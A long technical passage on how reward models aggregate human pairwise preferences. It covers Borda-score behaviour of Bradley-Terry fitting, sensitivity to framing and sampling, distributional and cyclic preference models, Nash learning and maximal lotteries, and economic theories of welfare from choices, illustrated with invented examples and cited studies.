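C comes first because it has the highest Borda score, which is a response's average chance of being preferred to each of the others. In the "keep" frame, the Borda scores are 0.45 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.55 for C. For example, C beats A 70% of the time and B 40% of the time, which averages 55%.

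Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this always happens if the developer samples pairs evenly. A short version of the proof uses the slope of the loss from the first section, which is $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))-p(y,y')$ for each pair:

1. At the best fit, the slopes for all the pairs containing $y$ sum to zero, so
$$\sum_{y'\neq y}\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)=\sum_{y'\neq y}p(y,y').$$
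The model can be wrong about every pair, but it predicts the right total for each response.
2. Add ½ to both sides, as if $y$ also competed against itself. The left side is now $S(r(y))$, where $S(t)=\sum_{y'}\sigma(t-r(y'))$ and the sum covers every response. The function $S$ is the same whichever response $y$ is.
3. $S$ increases with $t$, so a higher fitted score goes with a higher total on the right, and therefore with a higher Borda score.

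The theorem assumes unlimited labels and a model that can give each response any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a small penalty on large scores, because otherwise the score of a response that always wins would grow without limit. Real reward models can't set scores as freely, because one network scores the responses to every prompt. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward function that is linear in its features cannot reproduce the Borda rule in general. The Borda order is best treated as an approximation of the ranking a large network learns.

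Siththaranjan and colleagues developed the theorem to study hidden context, their term for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include annotators' identities and the wording of the question.

### How the mix of frames picks the winner

In the invented "discard" frame, the Borda scores are 0.625 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.375 for C, so A wins. The fitted scores are about 0.343, 0 and −0.343, and they predict every choice frequency to within two percentage points.

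If the developer pools labels from both frames without recording which is which, the result depends on the proportions. Only the labels for A against C matter, because the other two pairs have the same percentages in both frames. Let $k$ be the share of those labels from the "keep" frame. The Borda scores are then

$$A: 0.625-0.175k, \qquad C: 0.375+0.175k.$$

C overtakes A when $0.35k>0.25$, or $k>5/7$.

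| Share from "keep" frame (invented) | C over A | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.375 | A |
| 50% | 52.5% | 0.5375 | 0.50 | 0.4625 | A |
| 71.4% (5/7) | 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |
| 100% | 70% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | C |

A gets the highest score if a developer takes 70% of the A–C labels from the "keep" frame, but C does if the developer takes 75%, even though annotators behave identically in both cases. When the proportion is between 3/7 and 5/7, most labels favour C over A and the pooled majorities form a cycle, but A still has the highest score. Revealed choices don't determine which proportion is right, so unless the developer chooses it deliberately, the labelling schedule will set it by accident.

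### How the choice of pairs picks the winner

Collecting more labels for some pairs than for others can have the same effect within a single frame. If the developer collects 400 labels for A against B, 400 for B against C and 100 for A against C, the best fit to the same "keep" percentages gives A about 0.134, B 0 and C −0.134, which reverses the earlier order. With 200 labels for A against C, all three scores are equal.

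Leaving out a pair altogether can make any of the three answers win:

| Missing pair (invented data) | Fitted order |
|---|---|
| A and C | A-B-C |
| A and B | B-C-A |
| B and C | C-A-B |

In each case the scores fit the two remaining percentages exactly, so neither the training loss nor a test on the same kinds of pairs would reveal a problem.

According to *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), the Borda theorem may fail when some pairs are compared more often than others. A more general version still holds if the developer draws both responses independently from the same distribution. The fitted order then follows each response's chance of beating an opponent drawn at random from that distribution (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). The 400-400-100 schedule is equivalent to drawing B four times as often as A or C, which helps A because it usually beats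 B and hurts C because it usually loses to B.

Near-duplicates also change the mix of opponents. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of the Borda rule. If the developer adds two near-duplicates of B to the "keep" data and compares all pairs evenly, the Borda scores become 0.525 for A, 0.50 for each version of B and 0.475 for C. A now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and C. This could easily happen, because language models often write several similar answers to a prompt.

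Uneven sampling matters less when the choices fit a Bradley-Terry model, because the fitted scores, unlike raw win rates, account for the strength of each response's opponents. The comparisons must still link the responses well enough to estimate the scores. Pukdee and colleagues measure this by connectivity, which is low when two scoring functions can agree on the training pairs but differ on the responses that matter at test time.

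They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. Models trained on two datasets with many safety comparisons, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had low connectivity to the test set and were 74% to 75% accurate. A model trained on SHP had the highest connectivity and was 78% accurate, while one trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 82%. The test labels came from another reward model, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

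### When the Borda order is a fair summary

The Borda order ranks responses by a reasonable measure, which is how often annotators would choose each one over a typical alternative. It suits a developer who compares each pair equally often within a chosen frame, uses a realistic set of alternatives and wants widely acceptable answers.

In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins seven pairwise votes, blue six and green two, so red has the highest Borda score even though a majority rank blue first. The paper considers this counterintuitive, but there is a good case for red as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five people rank blue last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests that this preference for consensus may partly explain why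 chatbots can feel like a "safe average".

The Borda order can contradict majority preferences even when they contain no cycle, so it is a poor summary if the developer wants to respect majorities. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response X beats Y 60% of the time and Z 60% of the time, while Y beats Z 90% of the time. Y gets the highest score because its average win rate is 65%, compared with 60% for X. Y scores higher than X only because of its large win over Z, which may be irrelevant to a user choosing between X and Y.

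The Borda order also doesn't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them and very valuable to the minority who need it, but each label counts the same, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often.

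Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always tell from comparisons alone, even unlimited ones, which response has the higher average value. In their example, A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half of users and −1 to the other half. Half of users prefer B, and its average value is 1. If B were worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half, the choices would be identical but its average would be −1. The two orders do agree if the variation around each response's average is independent, has the same distribution for every response and meets a mild technical condition.

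A developer who wants a reward model to capture only what people choose can ignore how strong their preferences are, but should not then treat the scores as a measure of benefit.

The Borda rule can also reward dishonest labels. In the colour example, the three people who like blue best could claim to prefer green to red. Blue would then have six votes, green five and red four, so blue would win. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but people with a stake in the chatbot's answers might.

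### One label per pair

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard method works well in practice, even though it can overrule majorities, because of how developers collect labels. Developers usually pay for only one label per comparison, so every observed choice frequency is 0% or 100%. A response's Borda score then depends only on how many of its comparisons it wins.

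Suppose there are $n$ responses and each pair has exactly one label. A response that beats all the others has $n-1$ wins and every other response has fewer, so the unbeaten response gets the highest score. If all the labels fit a single ranking, the first response has $n-1$ wins, the second has $n-2$ and so on, and the fitted scores reproduce the ranking. If $n = 3$ and the responses form a cycle, each has one win and all three get the same score.

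This guarantee is limited because the "majority" on each pair is one person. In the invented "keep" frame, suppose a different randomly chosen annotator labels each pair. A wins both its comparisons 18% of the time, B 24% and C 28%, and the other 30% of the time the labels form a cycle. The method reproduces the labels it receives, but they may not match the majority of annotators. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts, so it may average over disagreements even when no exact comparison has more than one label.

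Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the good behaviour is "largely incidental" and results from limited labelling budgets. For developers who collect several labels per comparison, they propose replacing those labels with one majority verdict before training. The fitted scores then rank responses by how many rivals each one beats, which is known as the Copeland rule. Under this rule, blue wins the colour example, and X beats Y and Z.

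The Copeland rule gives all three answers equal scores in the "keep" frame, since each beats one rival, and makes A the winner in the "discard" frame. When the developer mixes the frames, A wins if less than 3/7 of the A–C labels come from the "keep" frame, and all three tie if more do. C never wins outright.

The drawback of training on majority verdicts is that a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority. The size of a score gap also no longer indicates how often people choose one option over the other. When the verdicts fit a ranking, wider gaps always lower the loss, so their size depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores. A developer who cares about the strength of revealed preferences as well as their direction should keep the original labels.

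### Showing what a single score hides

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. The range represents variation due to hidden context, such as differences between annotators, and can stay wide even with unlimited labels.

In the simpler version, the model gives each response an average score $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and treats the scores as normally distributed. The predicted chance that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ is

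$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training maximises the probability of the observed labels, as before. A second version divides the score range into ten fixed values and learns a probability for each.

The researchers summarise a dataset by calculating $r^2$, the share of total variation in scores that comes from differences between responses' average scores. A lower value suggests that hidden context matters more.

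The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Because the type of prompt revealed which standard applied, they used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data by the opposite standard. They then fine-tuned reward models on each type of label and on both combined.

| Training labels | $r^2$, normal version | $r^2$, ten-value version |
|---|---|---|
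| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the conflict without information about which standard each label used. But an $r^2$ of 0.53 indicates mixed standards in one version and a single standard in the other, so $r^2$ is useful for comparing datasets under the same version, not as an absolute test.

The spread can also change which response ranks higher. The researchers collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. A standard reward model trained on the combined labels ranked the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs. The ten-value version did so in 32.1% of pairs when the researchers compared average scores, but in only 13.4% when they compared the bottom 1% of each response's range. Its accuracy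 on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2% with both methods, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

Choosing the bottom of the range is a decision to be cautious, and it goes beyond matching annotators' choices. It makes sense for harmful requests, where a response with some strongly negative labels may be dangerous. For the Pell Grant, the same rule could penalise information that a minority badly needs, because opinions about it vary so much.

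A wide spread shows the developer where to look, but disagreement between annotators, a change of frame or careless labels could each produce one, so the developer still needs the repeats and randomised frames from the previous section to find the cause. The normal version also cannot reproduce a cycle, because it always predicts that the response with the higher average wins more than half the time. Models that can represent cycles are harder to fit. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) prove in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that such a model cannot have a concave log-likelihood if it describes each option by its own parameters. In Bradley-Terry fitting, concavity rules out inferior local optima.

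## Keeping the cycles with pairwise models and mixed policies

A developer who wants to preserve cycles can model the preference between two responses directly, without scoring either one. A pairwise model can match all three percentages in the invented "keep" frame, but it doesn't determine which answer the language model should give, because every answer in the cycle loses to another one.

### Modelling the preference between two responses

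Let $v(x,y)$ be the strength of preference for response $x$ over response $y$. The only requirement is

$$v(x,y) = -v(y,x),$$

so swapping the responses changes the sign and nothing else. Mathematicians call such a function skew-symmetric. One example is the margin, which is the chance that an annotator prefers $x$ minus the chance that they prefer $y$. Another is the log-odds, $\log\big(P(x \succ y)/P(y \succ x)\big)$, which the sigmoid turns back into a probability.

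The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the log-odds equal $r(x)-r(y)$, which rules out cycles. A general $v$ has no such restriction.

The most direct way to learn $v$ is to show a language model the prompt and both responses and train it to predict which one people choose. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) argue in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this makes the result much less sensitive to which pairs the developer collects. The 400-400-100 schedule from the previous section reversed the order of the fitted scores, but with enough labels, a model trained this way on the same schedule would still estimate 60%, 60% and 70%.

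*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two drawbacks of reading both responses together. The prediction can change with the order of the responses, which breaks the skew-symmetry. It also takes more computation, since 100 responses form 4,950 pairs, whereas a reward model needs 100 evaluations to score them.

### The General Preference Model

Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems with their General Preference Model, which reads each response once and represents it by a list of numbers, called an embedding. In the simplest version, response $x$ has two numbers, $a_x$ and $b_x$, and the log-odds are

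$$v(x,y) = a_x b_y - b_x a_y.$$

Swapping $x$ and $y$ reverses the sign automatically. If $b$ is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to $a_x-a_y$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If $b$ varies, the model can represent a cycle. These embeddings reproduce the "keep" data exactly:

| Answer (invented data) | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.405 |
| C | −1 | −0.847 |

For A over B, the formula gives $1 \times 0.405 - 0 \times 0 = 0.405$, which corresponds to 60%. It also gives 0.405 for B over C, and 0.847, or 70%, for C over A.

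Longer embeddings sum several of these terms. Zhang and colleagues prove that $2k$ numbers per response are enough to match any pattern of preferences among $k$ responses. Training uses the usual loss, with $v$ in place of the score gap. For stability, they scale every embedding to length 1 and weight each pair of numbers according to the prompt.

To test the model on cycles, the researchers built four small datasets from UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses that form a cycle when the criterion changes between comparisons. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The General Preference Model correctly predicted 100% of the test comparisons in all four datasets, while a Bradley-Terry model correctly predicted between 50.0%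 and 62.9%.

This confirms that the model can learn cycles, but the researchers created the cycles themselves by switching criteria. They also trained and tested on different comparisons from the same dataset, so the result doesn't show how well the model handles new prompts. The Bradley-Terry result is better than it looks, because no set of scores can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right. If the test weights them equally, the best possible accuracy is 67%.

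### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The General Preference Model cannot always represent a response that beats everything in a cycle. With two numbers per response, the embeddings are like positions on a clock face, and each response beats those less than half a turn ahead. Responses at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock form a cycle, but no position on the clock beats all three. Longer embeddings help, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that, for any fixed length, there are cycles in which no embedding can beat every response.

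The paper's solution is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which adds an ordinary score to the embedding:

$$v(x,y) = \underbrace{r(x)-r(y)}_{\text{transitive}} + \underbrace{c(x,y)}_{\text{cyclic}}.$$

A response with a high enough score beats everything in the cycle, however complicated the cycle is.

Many combinations of $r$ and $c$ give the same $v$, so the split needs another condition. The standard one is that each response's cyclic part averages to zero across all opponents. The score $r(x)$ is then the average of $v(x,y)$ over every $y$, including $x$ itself, plus a constant that doesn't affect score differences.

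In the invented "keep" data, the margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.4 for C over A. A's average margin is $(0+0.2-0.4)/3=-0.067$, B's is 0 and C's is 0.067. Subtracting the differences between these averages from the margins leaves the cyclic part.

| Pair (invented data) | Margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.200 | −0.067 | 0.267 |
| B over C | 0.200 | −0.067 | 0.267 |
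| C over A | 0.400 | 0.133 | 0.267 |
| Sum of squares | 0.240 | 0.027 | 0.213 |

The cyclic part accounts for $0.213/0.240$, or about 89%, of the squared margins. The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model splits log-odds rather than margins, which gives a cyclic share of 88%. A single score keeps only the transitive part, which ranks the answers in the Borda order, C-B-A. In the "discard" frame, the cyclic share of the squared margins is 2%.

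A large cyclic share doesn't prove that the cycles are real, because annotation noise also has a cyclic part. If annotators choose at random and the developer collects equally many labels for each pair, the expected cyclic share of the squared signal is $(n-2)/n$ for $n$ responses, which is a third for three responses and 80% for ten. A developer should therefore compare the measured share with what noise alone would produce.

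The trained model doesn't separate the two parts cleanly either. One trained model violated the zero-average condition, with embeddings that averaged about (0.13, −0.51). *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* acknowledges that the cyclic component may have learned some of the ranking. Developers should therefore calculate the cyclic share from the model's predicted preferences, as in the table above, rather than from the size of its internal components.

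On artificial data with one dominant response and three in a cycle, the hybrid model learned the dominant response faster than the General Preference Model and had higher final accuracy. Its advantage on RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four responses, was smaller:

| Base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model, best version | Hybrid Reward-Cyclic, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
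| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

Some of these differences are no larger than the effects of minor design choices. In one Llama version, removing the rule that embeddings have length 1 raised accuracy by 0.58 points, about as much as that version's 0.57-point advantage over Bradley-Terry. The benchmark mostly tests whether a model can identify a correct response, so a higher score is not evidence that people's preferences are cyclic.

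### Choosing a policy when no answer is best

A language model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it writes each response. If one response beats every other by majority, the policy can always write that response, which social choice theorists call the Condorcet winner. In a cycle there isn't one. Munos and colleagues therefore look for the policy with the best worst-case result against any rival policy:

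$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The formula describes a game between two players who each choose a policy and want people to prefer their response. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by switching policies.

For the "keep" data, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the probabilities of writing A, B and C. The policy must not lose on average to any single answer:

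1. Against A, the average margin is $-0.2b+0.4c$, so $2c \ge b$.
2. Against B, it is $0.2a-0.2c$, so $a \ge c$.
3. Against C, it is $-0.4a+0.2b$, so $b \ge 2a$.

Together these give $b \ge 2a \ge 2c \ge b$, so all of them must be equalities. The probabilities sum to 1, so the only solution is **A 25%, B 50% and C 25%**. This policy also ties with every mixture of answers, because its margin against a mixture is an average of its margins against A, B and C.

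In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C beats A by the largest margin, so B gets the highest probability, even though people don't choose B more often than C on average. B beats C, so giving B more probability keeps C from winning too often.

Optimizing a single score with no penalty for moving away from the starting model always produces C, which loses to B 60% of the time. The Nash policy has at least an even chance against any rival. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and a starting model that writes each answer equally often, the fitted scores from the previous section produce C 75% of the time, B 20% and A 5%. Both methods can therefore give a mixed policy, but the single-score mixture depends on the penalty and the starting model.

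### Maximal lotteries and Fishburn's utility theory

Social choice theorists already knew the Nash solution as a maximal lottery. The voting version uses margins instead of probabilities, but both have the same solution because $P=(1+\text{margin})/2$. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Kreweras introduced the idea and Fishburn developed it systematically. The equivalence holds for a single prompt with a finite set of responses and no penalty for diverging from the starting model.

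Fishburn also worked on the problem of one person with intransitive preferences. In his skew-symmetric bilinear utility theory, from the early 1980s, a person prefers lottery $p$ to lottery $q$ when

$$\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,v(x,y) > 0.$$

"Bilinear" means that the expression is an average of $v(x,y)$ weighted by the probabilities in both $p$ and $q$. If $v(x,y)=u(x)-u(y)$, it reduces to ordinary expected utility, in which the person prefers the lottery with the higher average $u$. If $v$ contains a cycle, there may be no single best option, but with finitely many options there is always a lottery to which the person prefers no other. A maximal lottery is a lottery of this kind, with the majority margin as $v$. But Fishburn's $v$ describes how strongly one person prefers an option, whereas a margin only counts how many people do.

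Maximal lotteries always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one, so they select A in the "discard" frame. Adding exact duplicates of an answer doesn't change the probabilities of the other answers. If the "keep" data included two extra copies of B, the three copies would share B's 50%, and A and C would stay at 25% each. Near-duplicates, however similar, can still change the lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* also argues that only maximal lotteries satisfy probabilistic versions of the main conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem, a classic result about the limits of voting rules.

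Munos and colleagues claim that the Nash policy changes more smoothly than the policy that maximizes a single score. In their example, the pooled preferences of three types of people form a cycle. When one type's share of the population rises from slightly below a third to slightly above it, the score-maximizing policy moves all its probability from one response to another. The Nash policy gives each response a probability close to one third in both cases.

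The policy can still change abruptly when a cycle appears or disappears. The table below mixes "keep" and "discard" labels for A against C, as in the previous section.

| Share of A–C labels from "keep" frame (invented) | C over A | Nash policy: A, B, C | Highest single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 100%, 0%, 0% | A |
| 50% | 52.5% | 44%, 11%, 44% | A |
| 71.4% (5/7) | 60% | 33%, 33%, 33% | Tie |
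| 100% | 70% | 25%, 50%, 25% | C |

When the share from the "keep" frame passes 3/7, C starts to beat A, and A's probability drops abruptly from 100% to about 50%. A developer who adopts the Nash solution therefore still has to decide which frame to use.

### Training a language model towards the mixture

With three answers, a short calculation finds the Nash policy. A language model can write far too many responses to calculate it this way, so Munos and colleagues use a form of self-play. The model writes one response, an opponent writes another, and the reward is the predicted chance that people prefer the first. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model. A penalty for diverging from the starting model makes the equilibrium unique, but also moves it away from the Nash policy of the game without the penalty.

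A cycle makes self-play hard to stabilise. A model that mostly writes B can improve its results by switching to A, then to C, then back to B. Many algorithms guarantee only that the average of the policies from training approaches the equilibrium, but developers normally deploy the latest policy. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy in their algorithm converges when the algorithm can adjust each response's probability separately. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) extends such guarantees to more realistic policies. It identifies a possible instability in simple self-play and proposes a stabilised version called Nash Prox.

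*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* trains a language model by emphasising the transitive part at first and gradually adding the cyclic part. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts with an AI judge, training with the hybrid model and this schedule gave a 46.8% win rate, compared with 40.9% for a Bradley-Terry model and standard self-play. However, the schedule gives the cyclic part no weight in the first round and a weight of only 0.42 in the third, when the transitive part has a weight of 1.58. The result is therefore weak evidence that preserving cycles caused the improvement.

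Pairwise models can also learn the same biases as reward models. Zhang and colleagues trained one language model with a small General Preference Model and another, in the same way, with a Bradley-Terry model. After three rounds, the first had a higher win rate (45.6% vs. 42.1%). But its responses were 17% longer, and its win rate was lower after adjusting for length (36.1% vs. 40.0%).

### Do cycles deserve to be kept?

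A pairwise model represents revealed choice more faithfully than a score does, but that matters less if the cycles are mistakes. The classic argument that they are is the money pump, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes described in 1955. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and currently has C:

1. They pay a small fee to exchange C for B.
2. They pay another to exchange B for A.
3. They pay a third to exchange A for C.

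The person now has what they started with, minus three fees, and would prefer to begin the same trades again. According to the argument, cyclic preferences are irrational because they lead a person to accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off by their own standards.

One reply is that a person who sees where the trades lead can refuse the first one. But *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) constructs a sequence of offers that exploits someone who does plan ahead. Another reply is that a person can adopt a policy of never paying to return to an earlier option. They must then sometimes decline a trade they would prefer if they considered it on its own.

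A developer can fall into a similar trap by replacing a model that writes B with one that writes A, then one that writes C, then one that writes B. Each new model beats its predecessor with at least 60% of annotators, but the developer pays for three training runs and ends up with the kind of model it started with. The Nash policy avoids this because no replacement can beat it on average. The money pump is therefore a strong argument against following each pairwise preference in turn, but not against recording the preferences.

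Regret theory goes further and explains why a reasonable person might have such preferences. Loomes and Sugden (1982), in *Regret Theory*, propose that people care about how an outcome compares with what they would have received from the option they rejected. Take three invented gambles whose payoffs depend on which of three equally likely events occurs:

| Invented gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
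|---|---|---|---|
| X | €3 | €1 | €2 |
| Y | €1 | €2 | €3 |
| Z | €2 | €3 | €1 |

Compared with Y, X pays €2 more in one event and €1 less in the other two. If missing out on €2 feels more than twice as bad as missing out on €1, a person will choose X over Y. By the same reasoning, they will choose Y over Z and Z over X. Loomes and Sugden respond to the money pump argument by saying that choosing X when the alternative is Y differs from choosing X when the alternative is Z. A preference between two options may not hold when all three are available, as they effectively are during a series of trades.

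Critics can object that all three gambles offer the same chances of €1, €2 and €3, so there is no reason to prefer one to another. Whichever side is right about gambles, regret gives a developer little reason to preserve annotators' cycles. Annotators can regret rejecting one of the two responses they compare, but this doesn't apply to users, who normally see only one answer.

Temkin argues in *Rethinking the Good* (2012) that "better than" itself may not be transitive, because different considerations can be relevant to different comparisons. This defence of intransitivity doesn't depend on regret. An annotator might reasonably choose the warmer of two answers when their accuracy is similar but the more accurate one when the gap is large. This may be a good description of how people judge, but a series of such choices, each giving up a little accuracy for warmth, can lead them to an answer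 they would have rejected in a direct comparison with the first. A developer who accepts Temkin's view still has to choose what the language model writes.

The money pump argument doesn't apply in the same way to cycles in a group's preferences, because every member may have a transitive ranking. The case for preserving these cycles is better than for cycles in one person's preferences, since they reflect a real disagreement that a single ranking would hide. They may also be common. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, even with three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

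*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* also describes a welfare argument for the Nash policy in a group. Suppose each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based on how much they value each response, with everyone's values on the same scale. Among methods that use only anonymous pairwise choices, a maximal lottery then has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare, apart from small terms. This guarantee weakens as people's choices follow their values more closely. The argument also assumes that each person has consistent scores, so it supports mixing for groups that disagree, not for individuals whose preferences are cyclic.

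### What one user receives

A mixed policy describes what happens over many requests, but a user who asks once receives one answer. Suppose users have the invented rankings from the section on testing: 30% A-B-C, 30% B-C-A, 30% C-A-B and 10% C-B-A. A randomly chosen user's results are then:

| Answer the user receives (invented data) | Policy that always writes C | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| Their first choice | 40% | 32.5% |
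| Their second choice | 30% | 35% |
| Their last choice | 30% | 32.5% |

Always writing C gives more people their first choice and fewer people their last than the Nash policy does. The Nash policy doesn't give the typical user a better answer, but it protects against losing a head-to-head vote with another policy, which may matter to a developer who wants majority support.

It also doesn't represent groups in proportion to their size. B is the first choice of 30% of people but receives 50% of the probability, while C is the first choice of 40% and receives 25%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes an alternative designed to be proportional to the population. This is difficult to achieve from pairwise percentages because different mixtures of rankings can produce the same percentages.

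If each user's own preferences are cyclic, randomising helps even less. A user who receives A would rather have C, one who receives C would rather have B, and one who receives B would rather have A. Users find the lottery acceptable only until they learn the result, and those who can ask for another answer may keep asking.

Whether randomising does harm depends on how the answers differ. For requests such as a poem, it gives people variety, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* suggests that sampling from a mixture may be especially valuable in creative work. In the buying-advice example, one user in four gets the answer that oversells, regardless of that user's needs. It would be better to show more than one answer, or to ask whether the user wants a blunt assessment. A pairwise model can help by identifying the requests on which people disagree, and the developer can use one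 without choosing answers at random.

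## True preference by deciding which frames count

In the invented data, 70% of annotators choose C over A in the "keep" frame, but only 35% do in the "discard" frame. If the target is true preference, the developer must decide which of these choices are evidence of what people want. Economists have proposed several ways to do this that use little more than the choices themselves.

### Choices that hold in every frame

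In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) describe a choice situation by the set of options, $X$, and the frame, $d$, which they call an "ancillary condition". Frames include the order of the options and the time of the choice.

They then define a cautious substitute for preference. A person *unambiguously chooses* $x$ over $y$ if they never choose $y$ when $x$ is available. If $C(X,d)$ is what the person is willing to choose in a situation, then

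$$x\,P^*\,y \quad\text{means}\quad y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ whenever } X \text{ contains both } x \text{ and } y.$$

The rule covers every situation in the "welfare-relevant domain", which is the set of situations whose choices the evaluator accepts as evidence.

Suppose each annotator compares A and C in both frames. Someone who picks A both times unambiguously chooses A over C, but someone who keeps C in one frame and throws it away in the other has no unambiguous choice. This relation applies to one person at a time. For a group, Bernheim and Rangel count a change as an improvement only if everyone unambiguously chooses it, and no switch from one answer to another in the invented data could meet that standard.

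The developer also needs a way to tell a frame from a feature of the answer. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A car's colour means the same to its owner whoever picks it, so colour is a feature of the car. The moment at which the owner chooses is a frame, because its meaning changes when someone else chooses for them. A reward model also makes decisions on a user's behalf. The user experiences C's warmth but never sees the words "keep" or "discard", so by this test the warmth is a feature of the answer and the wording is a frame.

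### Why there are no cycles, and what that costs

Suppose a person unambiguously chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Now let them choose from all three answers at once:

1. They can't choose B, because A is available.
2. They can't choose C, because B is available.
3. They can't choose A, because C is available.

They have to choose something, so this pattern is impossible. The same argument rules out longer cycles.

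The proof needs evidence about choices from larger sets, which pairwise labels don't provide. If an annotator sees only pairs and always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, the relation forms a cycle. Bernheim and Rangel give an example with this structure in which one more choice removes the cycle. If the annotator picks A from all three, they have chosen A when C was available, so they no longer unambiguously choose C over A. They still unambiguously choose A over B and B over C, so A is the only one of the three that no other answer beats. A developer can therefore break such cycles by also asking for the best of three.

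The relation doesn't rank options when choices between them conflict, as when an annotator keeps C in one frame and discards it in the other. This matters because the frame changes the choices of at least 35% of annotators in the invented example. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other relation can make more comparisons without sometimes implying that a person could do better than an option they chose. To rank the options for annotators whose choices conflict, the developer has to disregard some of those choices by removing situations from the welfare-relevant domain.

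Bernheim and Rangel treat choices themselves as a guide to welfare, without assuming that true preferences exist. A developer who believes in true preferences can use unambiguous choices as evidence of them, but must also assume that people don't make the same mistake in every frame.

### Inferring a preference from the way frames distort choices

*Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2012) assumes that each person has an underlying ranking that reflects their welfare, and that irrelevant circumstances distort the rankings they display. The analyst first conjectures which rankings a person with a given underlying ranking might display. The candidates for the underlying ranking are then those that could have produced every ranking the person displayed.

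In one of their examples, a person chooses among options *a*, *b* and *c*, which always appear in alphabetical order. The person's choices follow the ranking *c*-*a*-*b* on Mondays and *a*-*c*-*b* on Fridays. Suppose the person takes the first option that is good enough, or the best one if none is. On Mondays they pass over *a* and choose *c*, so *a* must have fallen short and *c* must be better. On Fridays their standards are lower, and they stop at *a*. The person therefore prefers *c* to *a*, although the unambiguous choice relation does not rank the two.

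Another of their examples is easy to adapt to the invented frames. A website highlights some products, which can only improve their position relative to the others. If a person chooses a product that the website didn't highlight over another, they must really prefer it. "Keep" might similarly draw attention to an answer's strengths and help C, while "discard" might draw attention to faults and help A. For annotators who keep C in one frame and discard it in the other, the conclusion depends on which of these effects exists:

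- If "keep" helps C and "discard" has no effect, they prefer A.
- If "discard" helps A and "keep" has no effect, they prefer C.
- If both effects exist, they could prefer either.

All three conjectures rule out the opposite kind of annotator, who keeps A in the "keep" frame but discards it in the "discard" frame. Finding many such annotators would be evidence against all three conjectures. Otherwise, the choices can't show which conjecture is right.

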